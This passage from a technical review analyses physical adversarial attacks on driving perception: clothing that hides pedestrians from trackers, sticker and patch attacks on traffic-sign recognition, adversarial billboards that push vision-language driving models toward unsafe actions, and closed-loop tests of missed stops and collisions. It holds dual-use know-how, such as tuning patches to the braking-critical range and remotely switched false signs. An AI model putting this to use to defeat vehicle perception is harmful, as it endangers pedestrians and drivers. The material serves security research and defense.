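| Tracker | Tracking attack success (%) | Longest loss (frames) | Fragmentation | Identity switches |
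|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 7.69 / 56.72 / 28.62 | 10 / 74 / 39 | 3.3 / 5.3 / 22.4 | 1.0 / 1.8 / 1.7 |
| ByteTrack | 8.46 / 89.46 / 61.47 | 8 / 47 / 17 | 3.7 / 9.7 / 13.4 | 1.0 / 2.1 / 1.3 |
| QDTrack | 14.62 / 29.23 / 36.92 | 13 / 13 / 12 | 3.1 / 7.9 / 12.7 | 1.0 / 1.0 / 1.0 |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.62 / 6.15 / 4.62 | 6 / 8 / 6 | not reported | not reported |

The attack seriously damaged tracking by DeepSORT and ByteTrack. ByteTrack keeps a lost track for 30 frames, so it deletes a track after a 47-frame loss but not after AdvReal's 17-frame loss. ByteTrack also uses low-confidence boxes to continue tracks, but that didn't protect it here, probably because the clothing pushed many scores too low even for the second matching pass.

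On QDTrack, AdvReal had the higher success rate, and the longest tracking loss was no longer with the clothing than without any attack. SiamRPN++ was almost unaffected, as expected for a tracker without a detector.

Fragmentation, which counts how often tracks are interrupted, is a poor guide to which attack is worse. Many short gaps raise it, but one long gap that ends the track may add little. Huang and colleagues report fragmentation for three trackers, and AdvReal interrupted tracks more often than the other attack on all three. On DeepSORT, however, AdvReal's longest loss was about half as long as the other attack's.

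Identity switches rose by about one at most. Long and colleagues found a similar result when they overlaid patches on recorded pedestrian videos. Against ByteTrack on MOT17, a clothing pattern aimed only at the detector scored 6.0 on their measure of identity switches. Their own patch, which also puts a competing box over the wearer, scored 79.5.

The frame and tracker tests are too different for one result to be derived from the other. The 89.71% against YOLOv2 is based on single images, while the 89.46% against ByteTrack is based on a tracker's output over a sequence. The main text includes neither a formula for the tracking success rate nor the name of the detector used with each tracker. A tracker's rules can also prolong a loss, because a person whose track has ended doesn't reappear in the output until H new detections arrive. This may partly explain why the losses on DeepSORT and ByteTrack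 exceed the 29-frame maximum from the detector test.

Newer detectors resist the clothing better. When Huang and colleagues trained it against YOLOv2 and tested it on newer models, YOLOv8n still found 63.81% of people, YOLOv10n 67.05% and YOLOv12n 92.38%. Most rival patches hid fewer people, with these detectors still finding over 90%. But if frames were independent, hiding a person from YOLOv8n in 36% of frames would take about 700 frames on average to cause six misses in a row. At the 7.6% implied for YOLOv12n, it would take about 50 hours of video.

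The paper reports conflicting results for other types of detector and doesn't reconcile them. In one comparison, clothing trained on YOLOv2 has a success rate of 79.24% against Faster R-CNN. In another, transfer from the YOLO family to Faster R-CNN ranges from 3.81% to 29.90%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that systems with aggressive smoothing over time may resist their attack, and they tested no defense that checks whole trajectories.

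### Runs in driving systems that reason in language

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and answers in text, to choose the car's next action. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) measured runs of successful attack frames on three such models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, by placing adversarial advertisements in a driving simulator. In one scenario, an image on a bus shelter was meant to make the car accelerate toward a pedestrian at a crosswalk. In the other, a highway billboard was meant to make it turn right into a concrete barrier.

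Under attack, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the attack. Fernandez and colleagues also measured the longest run of successful frames in each trial, which averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames depending on the model and scenario.

Each trial consisted of 8 to 12 images taken half a second apart, so a run of 6.2 images spans about 2.6 seconds and a run of 7.8 about 3.4 seconds. The car travels 22 meters in 2.6 seconds at the crosswalk scenario's 30 km/h. It travels 80 meters in 3.4 seconds at the highway scenario's 85 km/h, which is the entire distance over which the billboard was visible. Twelve images would take 5.5 seconds, or 130 meters at that speed, so either the car slowed down in the longer highway trials or the stated timing is only approximate.

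The successes were more clustered than expected by chance. In a ten-image trial with a 75% success rate, the longest run of successes would average 5.1 if outcomes were independent. Such a trial has about 7.5 successes, so runs of 6.2 to 7.8 mean that most successes fell in one block. Distance is the likely cause, because in the crosswalk scenario the attacks failed beyond 30 meters and within 5 meters, and worked best in between.

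Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a filter requiring 3 to 5 frames to agree would fail because the attacks last for 6 to 8 frames. This is plausible for a filter that receives two images a second, since the attack succeeded on at least five consecutive images in 80% of trials with Dolphins. But they didn't test such a filter, and waiting for five agreeing images would also delay correct reactions by two seconds, in which a vehicle at 30 km/h travels 17 meters.

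The result doesn't carry over directly to a tracker that processes 30 frames a second, because it would process 14 frames between sampled images that the study didn't examine. Most of those frames probably had the same outcome as their neighbors, but a single detection among them would reset the count toward R.

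## Traffic signs that cars remember by position

Every tracker described so far can lose an object that the detector keeps missing. Some production cars treat road signs differently. Once they have read a sign, they remember it until they have driven past its position. A hiding attack that starts working only after the car has read the sign therefore has no effect, no matter how many later frames it succeeds in. The main evidence comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which tested published attacks on cars as well as on detectors.

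### Printed attacks on four commercial cars

Researchers tested four commercial vehicle models that read road signs. They printed hiding attacks from earlier academic work and drove toward the altered signs at 5 mph from about 50 meters away. They ran each of 30 combinations of car and altered sign three times, and the attack worked in 2 of the 30 (6.67%). The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% against detectors that the attacks were not designed for.

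The 51.6% is the mean of three very unequal success rates against a detector: 18.9% for an attack called RP2, 46.1% for the stickers by Zhao and colleagues, and 89.8% for an attack called FTE. The road test instead records whether the car registered the sign at all during a whole approach, so some drop from 51.6% would be expected even if the cars' detectors were as easy to fool as the ones in the laboratory. Two successes is also a small count. If the combinations were independent trials, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 22%, but they are not fully independent, because the same cars and attacks recur.

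The slow approach also made the test hard for the attacker. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 meters at 5 mph, but under four at 30 mph. The detector had about six times as many chances to find the sign as it would have on an ordinary road, and a single detection may have been enough for the car to remember it.

UC Irvine, where some of the researchers worked, publicized the successes. Its press release (UC Irvine, 2025) emphasizes the "low cost and ease" of sticker attacks and describes cars that miss real signs or detect ones that aren't there. Attacks on production cars are possible, as the release indicates, but 28 of the 30 combinations failed.

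### Testing what a car remembers

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models kept the sign in memory, which the researchers call spatial memorization.

A tracker that counts misses could not keep a sign that long with any of the settings listed earlier. At 30 frames a second, 20 seconds is 600 missed frames and 60 seconds is 1,800, while the largest R in the earlier table is 120. Coasting also ends after a set number of missed frames wherever the object is, whereas a remembered sign lasts until the car reaches a certain place, which may take two seconds or, if the car is waiting in traffic, several minutes.

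Remembering signs by position makes sense because, unlike other cars, they don't move. A sign's stored position can become wrong only through error in the car's estimate of its own movement. That error grows with the distance driven, so a car that stands still for a minute adds almost none.

The test measured only the cars' outward behavior, so it can't show how the manufacturers store signs. The shortest exposure was one second, and the cars that had a memory could store the sign within that time, so one second is only an upper limit on the exposure they need. They may need much less, and the metrics below depend heavily on the exact figure.

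### From frame scores to SysHA and SysAA

With this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to prevent the car from storing the sign throughout the approach, while an appearing attack only has to get a false sign stored once. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* accounts for this difference with two metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Researchers can calculate both from ordinary per-frame scores without buying a car.

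Let d be the distance from which the car detects the sign when there is no attack, v the car's speed, and t the shortest time in which the car can memorize a sign. In time t the car travels v × t meters. The approach therefore contains

m = d / (v × t)

stretches of road, each just long enough to memorize the sign. If the attack has a success rate f in each stretch, and the stretches are independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all of them is the product of the rates:

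SysHA = f(1) × f(2) × … × f(m)

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every stretch, so its chance of success is

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(m))

Suppose the car could detect the sign for five seconds and needs one second to memorize it, so m = 5, and the attack succeeds in 50% of frames throughout. SysHA is then 0.5^5, or 3.1%, while SysAA is 1 − 0.5^5, or 96.9%, even though both attacks have the same per-frame success rate. With m = 2, the figures are 25% and 75%.

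An average over the whole approach can be even more misleading when the attack works on only part of the road. If it succeeds in every frame of either the first or last half of the frames and in none of the others, its average is 50%. The car memorizes a sign that it detects throughout either half, so a hiding attack with this pattern always fails and an appearing attack always succeeds.

Researchers rarely measure success in stretches of exactly v × t meters. They usually have n equal distance bands, such as six bands of five meters. The metric then multiplies the rates for the bands and adjusts the exponent:

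SysHA = (f(1) × f(2) × … × f(n))^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − ((1 − f(1)) × (1 − f(2)) × … × (1 − f(n)))^(m/n)

At 30 mph, a car covers 13.4 meters a second. If it can detect the sign from 30 meters and needs one second to memorize it, m is 2.24. With six bands, the exponent is 0.37, so each five-meter band counts as a bit more than a third of a stretch.

### Why SysAA is never below SysHA

The paper proves that when hiding and appearing attacks have the same success rate in each band, SysAA is at least as large as SysHA. If each band is one stretch, this is because an attack that succeeds in every stretch has also succeeded in at least one, so the chance of "at least one" can't be smaller than the chance of "all". The two chances differ by the probability that the attack succeeds in some stretches and fails in others.

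That argument doesn't require the stretches to be independent, because "all" implies "at least one" however the successes cluster. Independence affects the size of the gap between the two metrics but not their order.

The published proof that SysAA is at least SysHA writes out the mixed outcomes as if the adjusted rates were still probabilities, which is true only when a band and a stretch have the same length. But the result holds whenever m is at least 1. Let A be the geometric mean of the rates f(i), and B the geometric mean of the failure rates 1 − f(i), so that SysHA is A^m and SysAA is 1 − B^m. A geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary average, so A + B is at most 1. Raising A and B to the power m cannot make them larger, so A^m + B^m is also at most 1, and SysAA is at least SysHA.

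If m is below 1, the result can fail. The formulas don't make sense there, because the sign leaves the camera's view before the car has had time to memorize it. With f = 50% and m = 0.5, for example, they give a SysHA of 71% and a SysAA of 29%. On a fast road, m could fall below 1. A car at 70 mph covers 31 meters in a second, so if it needs a full second to memorize a sign and can read it only within 30 meters, m is just under 1. The researchers calculated scores only for speeds and times that give an m well above 1.

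### What happened to earlier attacks

The researchers printed three published hiding attacks on stop signs, measured them outdoors at distances up to 30 meters, and compared the average frame score with SysHA. They tested each attack on the detector it was designed for and on six others.

| Hiding attack | Frame score, own detector | SysHA, own detector | Frame score, other detectors | SysHA, other detectors |
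|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Stickers by Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Each SysHA value is an average over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and 20 possible memorization times from 0.05 to 1 second.

RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 meters but in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 meters. FTE worked well at close range but hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 meters. Because the overall score is a product across distance bands, one weak band lowers the whole score. For the same reason, RP2 and FTE have higher SysHA values against unfamiliar detectors than against their own, even though their frame scores are lower.

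Appearing attacks, by contrast, score higher at the system level than per frame. The attack that Zhao and colleagues designed to create a false stop sign had a frame score of only 29.1% on its own detector, about a third of their hiding attack's score. Its SysAA is 87.6%, nearly twice the hiding attack's SysHA of 45.1%. Against the six other detectors, the appearing attack rises from a frame score of 31.7% to a system score of 64.2%, while the hiding attack falls from 38.9% to 12.4%. Frame scores alone make the hiding attack look more dangerous, which is probably wrong for a car with this kind of memory.

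A better attack design can also seem less useful under the new metrics. Zhao and colleagues had proposed a pattern with separate parts for near and far distances. Adding it to an RP2 appearing attack raised the average frame score from 67.6% to 82.8%, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%, an improvement the paper calls almost negligible.

That conclusion holds only if the attacker's aim is to have the car store the sign at some point before passing it. Much of the gain came at longer distances. Between 15 and 20 meters, for example, the frame score rose from 66.9% to 88.3%. This matters because a car is much more likely to brake for a false stop sign it registers at 20 meters than for one it registers at 5 meters.

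### How far the formulas can be trusted

The largest uncertainty is the memorization time t. For the stickers by Zhao and colleagues at 30 mph, the formula gives a SysHA of 3% if the car needs 0.1 seconds to memorize the sign, 50% if it needs half a second, and 70% if it needs a full second. The published 45.1% averages over a range of times that the researchers assumed, with one second as the limit from their memory test. It could be far too high or far too low for a particular car. Speed also matters. If t is one second, the same stickers would have a 70% chance of hiding the sign at 30 mph but only 12% at 5 mph, the speed of the commercial tests. By the paper's formula, the 6.67% therefore probably understates how often these attacks would succeed on a normal road.

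The formulas also use the average frame score as the chance that a whole stretch passes without the car memorizing the sign. If a hiding attack succeeds in 50% of frames, the formula gives a 50% chance for a stretch of 20 frames. The real chance depends on the order of successful and failed frames and on what the car needs in order to store a sign. Suppose the car stores a sign after H consecutive detections, the camera takes 20 frames a second, and the attack's success in each frame is independent of the others. Over five seconds, an attack that succeeds in 50% of frames would keep the sign out of memory 0.03% of the time if H = 3, and 45% of the time if H = 6. With H = 6, the memorization time is 0.3 seconds and SysHA would be about one in 100,000, far below 45%.

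SysHA would be exact if every frame within a stretch had the same outcome and neighboring stretches were independent. These conditions are hard to satisfy together, because consecutive frames tend to share an outcome even when the formula puts them in different stretches. Using a separate rate for each distance band partly solves this problem, since distance is a major cause of clustering, but it doesn't account for causes that last for the whole approach, such as the light, the weather or the quality of the print.

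In the extreme case, an attack works for the entire approach on half of all days and not at all on the others. The frame score is again 50%, and the hiding and appearing attacks both have real success rates of 50%. The figures of 3.1% and 96.9% in the five-stretch example therefore hold only if success in each stretch is independent of success in the others. If an attack has a 50% chance in every stretch but its successes tend to come on the same approaches, its real chance of hiding the sign is between 3.1% and 50%, and its real chance of creating a false one is between 50% and 96.9%.

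Neither metric considers where on the road the car stores the sign. SysHA counts an attack as a failure if the car stores the sign at any point, even five meters before the stop line. Wang and colleagues put the braking distance at 30 mph at around 15 meters, so a car that stores the sign closer than that is too late to make a normal stop. Counting only the bands beyond 15 meters, with t at one second, raises RP2's chance of success at 30 mph from 15% to 85%. SysHA is a reasonable measure of whether the car ever stores the sign, but it can greatly understate the chance that the car fails to stop in time.

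### Memory or poor transfer?

The researchers conclude that spatial memorization may be a major factor in the low success rate on commercial cars, and their rescoring seems to support this. Against unfamiliar detectors, the three attacks averaged a frame score of 39.1% and a SysHA of 12.6%. If the frame score were the chance of success, about 12 of the 30 combinations would succeed. If SysHA were, about four would, which is closer to the two that actually did.

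The results for individual cars are evidence against memory being the main protection. If it were, the car without memory should have been the easiest to fool. But the one model of the four that showed no memory in the test resisted all six attacks tried on it, and both successes were on a model with memory. Six attacks on one car are too few to rule out memory as the main protection, since at a 39.1% success rate all six would fail about 5% of the time by chance. Still, the simplest explanation for that car is that the attacks didn't work on its detector, and the same could be true of many of the failures on the other three.

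The designer of an attack on a commercial car can't inspect the car's software, so they train the pattern on a public detector and hope it transfers, meaning that it also fools the car's private detector. Transfer is uncertain. For FTE, the original paper reported 89.8% success against unfamiliar detectors, but the new measurement found 35.7%, even before accounting for the car's memory of signs.

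A different experiment could separate the two causes by testing each printed attack on a car in one distance band at a time and clearing the car's memory between tests. Poor transfer would explain the attack's failure if the car read the altered sign in nearly every band, and memory would explain it if the car read the sign in only one.

The two successful attacks show that memory isn't a complete defense. If an attack fools the car's detector throughout the approach, the car has no sign to remember. In these tests, that meant keeping the sign hidden from the detector while the car drove toward it at 5 mph.

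### Follow-up tests in 2025 and 2026

Some of the same researchers later tested an appearing attack on production cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, which uses an image generator to make patterns that resemble logos or graffiti but that detectors classify as road signs. The researchers drove two cars from leading brands past printed patterns ten times in each scenario and watched the display for a false 5 km/h limit or a false "Children Crossing" sign. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of passes. After each pass, the researchers drove the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so a sign stored on one run couldn't count as a success on the next.

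The rates of 97% for an appearing attack and 6.67% for hiding attacks fit the asymmetry that SysAA and SysHA predict. But the comparison is loose because DiffSign is newer and transfers much better between detectors. It averaged 82.7% success in digital tests on eight detectors, while the poster attack by Zhao and colleagues had a success rate of 98.6% on its own detector and between 0.5% and 20.4% on the other seven.

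The 97% also doesn't show that memory made a weak attack strong, because the production cars were tested on a sunny afternoon and the speed-limit pattern's frame score in sunlight was already 97.7%. The case where memory could have made a large difference is the false stop sign at night, which had a frame score of 47.8%. Ma and colleagues write that memory can raise this to 100% for the whole system, but they didn't test it on a production car at night. The average alone doesn't support 100%, since SysAA would be 73% with two independent stretches at 47.8% and 96% with five. SysAA reaches 100% only if the pattern works in every frame of at least one distance band, which is possible because the pattern's failures at night were concentrated at longer distances.

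The same study offers a good test of whether a false sign matters if the car stores it late. In a driving simulator, a car stopped for the DiffSign pattern in all ten runs and for the older poster in none. Ma and colleagues explain that the older poster fooled the detector only from about 15 meters away, too late to affect the car's decision. In the earlier study, that poster attack had a SysAA of 87.6%. The setups differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a high SysAA doesn't guarantee that a car will stop.

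Newer attacks add ways to control when and where the pattern takes effect. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2025) proposes retroreflective patches, which send light back toward its source, so a car's own headlights activate them. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) uses near-infrared light, which people can't see, to display a changing image that the attacker can switch on remotely. It reports high success rates in tests with two traffic signs and 12 recognition models at up to 20 meters.

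For a car that remembers signs, a remote switch is much more useful for creating a false sign than for hiding a real one. The attacker could show a false sign just long enough for the car to store it, then turn it off. To hide a real sign, the attacker would have to turn the light on before the car first reads the sign. A car that can read a stop sign from 30 meters takes three quarters of a second at 30 mph to come within the 20 meters that Kühr and colleagues tested. If the car can memorize the sign in less time than that, even a perfect attack at 20 meters would come too late.

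## From lost tracks to missed stops and collisions

Losing a track does harm only if the track is missing when the car has to act. For a stop sign, the car has to act by the last point where it can still brake to a stop before the line. If the tracker confirms the sign one second after that point, the effect is practically the same as never confirming it.

### The last point for braking

A car moving at speed v that brakes with constant deceleration a needs this distance to stop:

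d = v² / (2a)

At 30 mph, v is 13.4 m/s. With hard braking of 6 m/s², d is 180 / 12, or 15 meters. At 35 mph it is 20.4 meters. Wang and colleagues give distances of around 15 and 20 meters, so their main experiments evidently assume braking of about 6 m/s². They also tested gentle braking of 3.4 m/s², which nearly doubles the distance.

| Speed | Hard braking (6 m/s²) | Gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) |
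|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10.4 m | 18.4 m |
| 30 mph | 15.0 m | 26.4 m |
| 35 mph | 20.4 m | 36.0 m |

The formula leaves out the time before the brakes engage. With H = 4 and 20 frames a second, confirming a track takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels another 2.7 meters.

Wang and colleagues use the term "system-critical range" for the stretch of road where detections matter. It begins at the farthest point where the detector sometimes finds an unpatched sign, because beyond that there are no detections for an attack to suppress. It ends at the minimum braking distance, because closer than that the car cannot stop in time even if the detector finds the sign. A per-frame score averaged over the whole approach gives frames outside this range the same weight as frames inside it.

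### Why a 71% attack caused no violations

In the 2023 study, the simulated car failed to detect stop signs at the rates measured in the road footage, with each rate based on at least 400 video frames. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector found the sign, for the distance bands that matter most for braking.

| Detector and sign | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | 30–35 m |
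|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, no patch | 71.3% | 31.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| YOLOv2, RP2 patch | 76.2% | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| YOLOv3, no patch | 100% | 100% | 80.1% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| YOLOv3, stickers by Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 90.4% | 38.2% | 0% | 0% |
| YOLOv3, FTE patch | 100% | 87.3% | 42.9% | 0.6% | 0% |
| YOLOv5, no patch | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 89.4% | 52.3% |
| YOLOv5, FTE patch | 100% | 99.7% | 88.2% | 48.4% | 3.9% |

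RP2 scored 71.2% per frame against YOLOv2. Between 10 and 20 meters, however, the detector found the patched sign slightly more often than the plain one. The patch hid the sign only at closer range, where a car at 25 mph can no longer stop. The stickers and the FTE patches worked, but mostly at distances where the car still had plenty of room to stop. At 30 mph, the car must detect the sign by 15 meters to stop in time, and YOLOv3 found the stickered sign in 90.4% of frames just before that point.

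The finding of no violations covers fewer cases than it appears to. The study's first results table reports one 0% figure per attack for 25, 30 and 35 mph combined. A later table leaves out RP2 at 30 and 35 mph and FTE on YOLOv3 at 35 mph, because it includes only speeds at which the car always stopped for an unpatched sign. The braking formula explains the gaps for YOLOv2. At 30 mph the car must register the sign while still more than 15 meters away, and at that range YOLOv2 detects even an unpatched sign in less than a third of frames. The 0% for the 71.2% attack is therefore based on ten runs at 25 mph, and ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate as high as 26%.

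The fifth attack, the stickers against Faster R-CNN, is not a useful test because it rarely fooled the detector. Its frame score was 5.2%, and the detector found the sign in every frame closer than 40 meters. Wang and colleagues suspect that their copy of the detector differed from the one the stickers were made for.

### Patches tuned to the critical range

Wang and colleagues then changed how designers train such patches. Training shows the patch to the detector at many sizes, so that it works at many distances, and earlier attacks drew those sizes uniformly. A moving camera doesn't produce uniform sizes. The size of the sign in the image is

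s = L × f / D

where L is the sign's real size, f the camera's focal length and D the distance. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s². A car takes twice as long to go from 40 meters to 20 as from 20 to 10, although the sign doubles in size in both cases. The first change was to draw training sizes in this proportion, which favors small ones.

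The second change was to train only on sizes that occur in the critical range. In pure simulation, an RP2 patch trained on every size from 30 to 416 pixels hid the sign in 98.6% of frames at 4 to 5 meters, but in at most 1% between 10 and 20 meters. A patch trained on 30 to 100 pixels hid it in 68% to 81% of frames between 10 and 20 meters.

The table compares the original patches with patches trained using both changes. Each cell gives the original figure first, and each violation rate comes from ten runs.

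| Attack | Frame score | Violations, 25 mph | Violations, 30 mph | Violations, 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71.2% / 87.8% | 0% / 100% | left out | left out |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% / 70.4% | 0% / 40% | 0% / 100% | left out |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% / 62.3% | 0% / 10% | 0% / 80% | 0% / 100% |

The average violation rate rose from 0% to about 72%, while frame scores rose by 17 to 21 points. The 10% in the last row came from a further variant of the patch with smoother colors. Without that change, the tuned patch caused no violations at 25 mph either.

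With only the first change, RP2's frame score rose from 71.2% to 74.2%, but the car ran the stop sign in nine of ten runs, up from none. The patch had become much more effective between 10 and 20 meters (from 23.8% to 51.2% in the nearer band and from 65.4% to 99.3% in the farther one) and much less effective closer than five meters, so the two effects mostly canceled out in the average.

Averaging over the critical range helps only if the range matches the vehicle's speed. The study's critical-range averages can be reproduced only if the range starts at 5 meters, which is shorter than the braking distance at every speed tested. For FTE on YOLOv5, that average rises from 26.6% to 57.4%. At 35 mph, the relevant bands are those from 20 to 35 meters, where the average success rate rises from 53% to 98%.

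The confirmation calculation from earlier sections accounts for most of these results. At 30 mph, the car has about seven frames between 20 and 15 meters, and YOLOv5 detects the tuned sign in 52.8% of them. A tracker with H = 4 would fail to confirm the sign in time in 81% of approaches, and the simulated car ran the sign in 80%. The calculation also predicts almost no violations at 25 mph and almost certain ones at 35 mph, as the study found. It is less accurate for the original RP2 patch at 25 mph, where it predicts violations in roughly 30% of runs but the study had none in ten. The simulated tracker may have confirmed signs sooner than H = 4 implies.

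### Deleting the track or blocking it

To see whether tracker settings matter, Wang and colleagues reran FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with three pairs of thresholds and two braking strengths.

| H and R | Original patch, gentle braking | Original patch, hard braking | Tuned patch, gentle braking | Tuned patch, hard braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 (Baidu Apollo) | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 and 5 (Autoware.AI) | 50% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
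| 4 and 40 (research tracker) | 40% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With ten runs per cell, the 20%, 50% and 40% rates are two, five and four violations, too few to rank the settings. The gentle-braking columns are less trustworthy than the hard-braking ones because at 3.4 m/s² the car needs 36 meters to stop, and at that distance YOLOv5 finds even an unpatched sign in only a quarter of frames. A car that never braked harder than that would usually overrun the line without any attack. The table has no row for an unpatched sign, so nobody can tell how many of these violations the patch caused.

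At R = 40, the tuned patch must have kept the tracker from confirming the sign at all. YOLOv5 doesn't find even a plain sign beyond 40 meters, and the car has to brake by about 20 meters. At 35 mph and 20 frames per second, the car covers the 20 meters between those points in about 25 frames. The tracker drops a confirmed track only after 40 misses, so if it had confirmed the sign at any point in those frames, it would still have had the track when the car needed to brake. Yet the car ran the sign in all ten runs with hard braking.

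Raising R from 6 to 60 would therefore have made no difference against the tuned patch at this speed. Hard braking helped against the original patch because it moved the last braking point from 36 meters to 20, which gave the tracker about 20 more frames to collect its four detections.

### Pedestrians

The same study contains the best evidence against its own conclusion that earlier attacks cannot affect the whole vehicle. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a published adversarial T-shirt that hides its wearer from the detector. The original shirt, with no tuning, caused a collision in about 47% of runs, so their conclusion holds, at most, for their stop signs.

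The table again lists the original attack first and the tuned one second. Each frame score is the average of the published rates for the nine distance bands.

| Detector | Frame score | Collisions, 25 mph | Collisions, 30 mph | Collisions, 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 67% / 64% | 20% / 50% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 54% / 64% | 0% / 50% | 50% / 100% | 80% / 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 53% / 56% | 0% / 70% | 10% / 80% | 60% / 90% |

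On YOLOv5, tuning raised the frame score by three points and the average collision rate from 23% to 80%. On YOLOv2, the frame score fell, but collisions at 25 mph rose.

The original shirt did better than the original sign patches because it worked closer to the car. Between 15 and 25 meters, it hid its wearer from YOLOv5 in about 37% of frames. The FTE patch hid the sign in 0.3% of frames between 15 and 20 meters and 11.8% between 20 and 25 meters. But the published collision table has no column for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, and YOLOv2 detected even unpatched stop signs too late at 30 mph. Some of the collisions in the table may therefore be due to the detector rather than the attacks.

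### What the simulation leaves out

YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 date from 2017 and 2018, and Huang and colleagues found in their clothing tests that newer detectors resist many patches better. The attackers also had full knowledge of the detector. The road footage came from a phone on sunny days, and the car used only its camera.

Real misses and detections come in blocks, so dropping detections independently also makes track deletion too rare and makes it too easy to prevent a track from being confirmed. For example, with the tuned YOLOv5 patch at 30 mph, the detector finds the sign in 52.8% of frames between 15 and 20 meters. If it found the sign in all of those frames on some approaches and in none of them on the rest, the tracker would confirm the sign in about half of approaches instead of a fifth, and violations would fall from about 80% to about 47%.

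### Closed-loop tests in 2025 and 2026

In a closed-loop test, unlike in a recorded video, the car's reactions change what it sees next. Researchers have run several such tests since the 2023 study, using quite different rules for when the car brakes.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense against the tuned patch in another simulator, CARLA. The simulated car starts to brake once the detector has found the sign in three frames within a short window, two of them consecutive. It stopped safely for a plain sign at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. Without the defense, the patch made the car miss more stops the faster it drove. Shifting the patch's brightness toward the scene's weakened the attack, but at 40 km/h the car still missed over half its stops when the brightness was shifted most of the way, and more than 10% when it was fully matched.

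Going from 20 to 40 km/h makes it harder for the car to stop in time because it halves the number of frames over any stretch of road and quadruples the braking distance, from 2.6 to 10.3 meters at 6 m/s². How often the detector ran made little difference to the undefended car, although more frames should help if each one is a new chance to detect the sign. This suggests that the patch's success depended on distance, so extra frames at the same distance mostly repeated the same result.

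The same team also tested the patch outdoors by printing it, fixing it to a real sign and filming it from an approaching vehicle. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 meters, hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 meters, and hid it in every frame between 8 and 4. A car at 40 km/h would have had 14 clear frames before it needed to brake, enough to confirm the sign several times over. In a second physical test, filmed at 20 km/h during an outside vehicle-security challenge, two versions of the patch hid the sign from the undefended detector in 76% and 72% of frames. Wu and colleagues don't break those figures down by distance, so it is unclear whether the car would have confirmed the sign in time. Neither test used the detector's output to drive a real car, and all the missed stops come from the simulator.

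Their defense has a mode that saves compute by running extra randomized detectors only after a tracked object has vanished abruptly for three frames. This mode prevented every missed stop up to 35 km/h but allowed a rare one at 40 km/h, because a sign that the car never tracked can't trigger the extra detectors. Running them all the time prevented every missed stop.

Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, used a small robot car on an indoor track to measure how long a detection gap must last to cause a failure. Once the detector was finding the stop sign steadily, they overlaid a patch on the sign's image during the braking phase. The car's braking rule uses accumulated detections and the estimated distance to the sign, and late braking counted as a failure.

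| Length of attack | Frames lost | Failed stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7–8 | 50% |
| 1 s | 15–16 | 90% |
| 3 s | 48–58 | 100% |

Half a second was enough to make the car miss half its stops, although over a ten-second approach it would give a per-frame attack success rate of 5%. Patches covering 30% or 60% of the sign lowered the detector's confidence but let occasional detections through, and the car stopped every time. It failed every time when the patch covered 90% or more. In the main trial, the car missed 25 of 30 stops under attack and none without it. The exact count is uncertain because Tsai and colleagues describe ten runs of two stops per setting, which makes 20 stops. A patch covering 90% of a sign is also close to simply covering the sign, so the duration results are more useful.

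In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a simulated car brakes as soon as its detector finds the stop sign with enough confidence. Driving at 85 km/h in CARLA, it stopped for the plain sign and passed the attacked one. At that speed the car needs 46 meters to stop even when braking hard, so the attack only had to work while the sign was still distant and small in the image. The result provides little evidence about the speeds at which drivers usually approach stop signs.

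Making an object appear in the wrong place can be as harmful as hiding it. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tests attacks on cars that share what their laser sensors detect. In closed-loop CARLA runs, making a car in the next lane appear in the victim's lane caused needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads, and the victim lost about half its speed within a second. Making a stopped car appear outside the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, the victim was still traveling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. With so few cases, the difference between these rates may be chance, but ControlLoc's simulated attacks also caused needless stops at least as often as collisions.

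*SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks that includes some experiments, found that brief errors could break tracking and trajectory prediction on recorded driving data, depending on the tracker. Recorded data can't show whether the car would have braked in time.

### Attacks that make the tracker late

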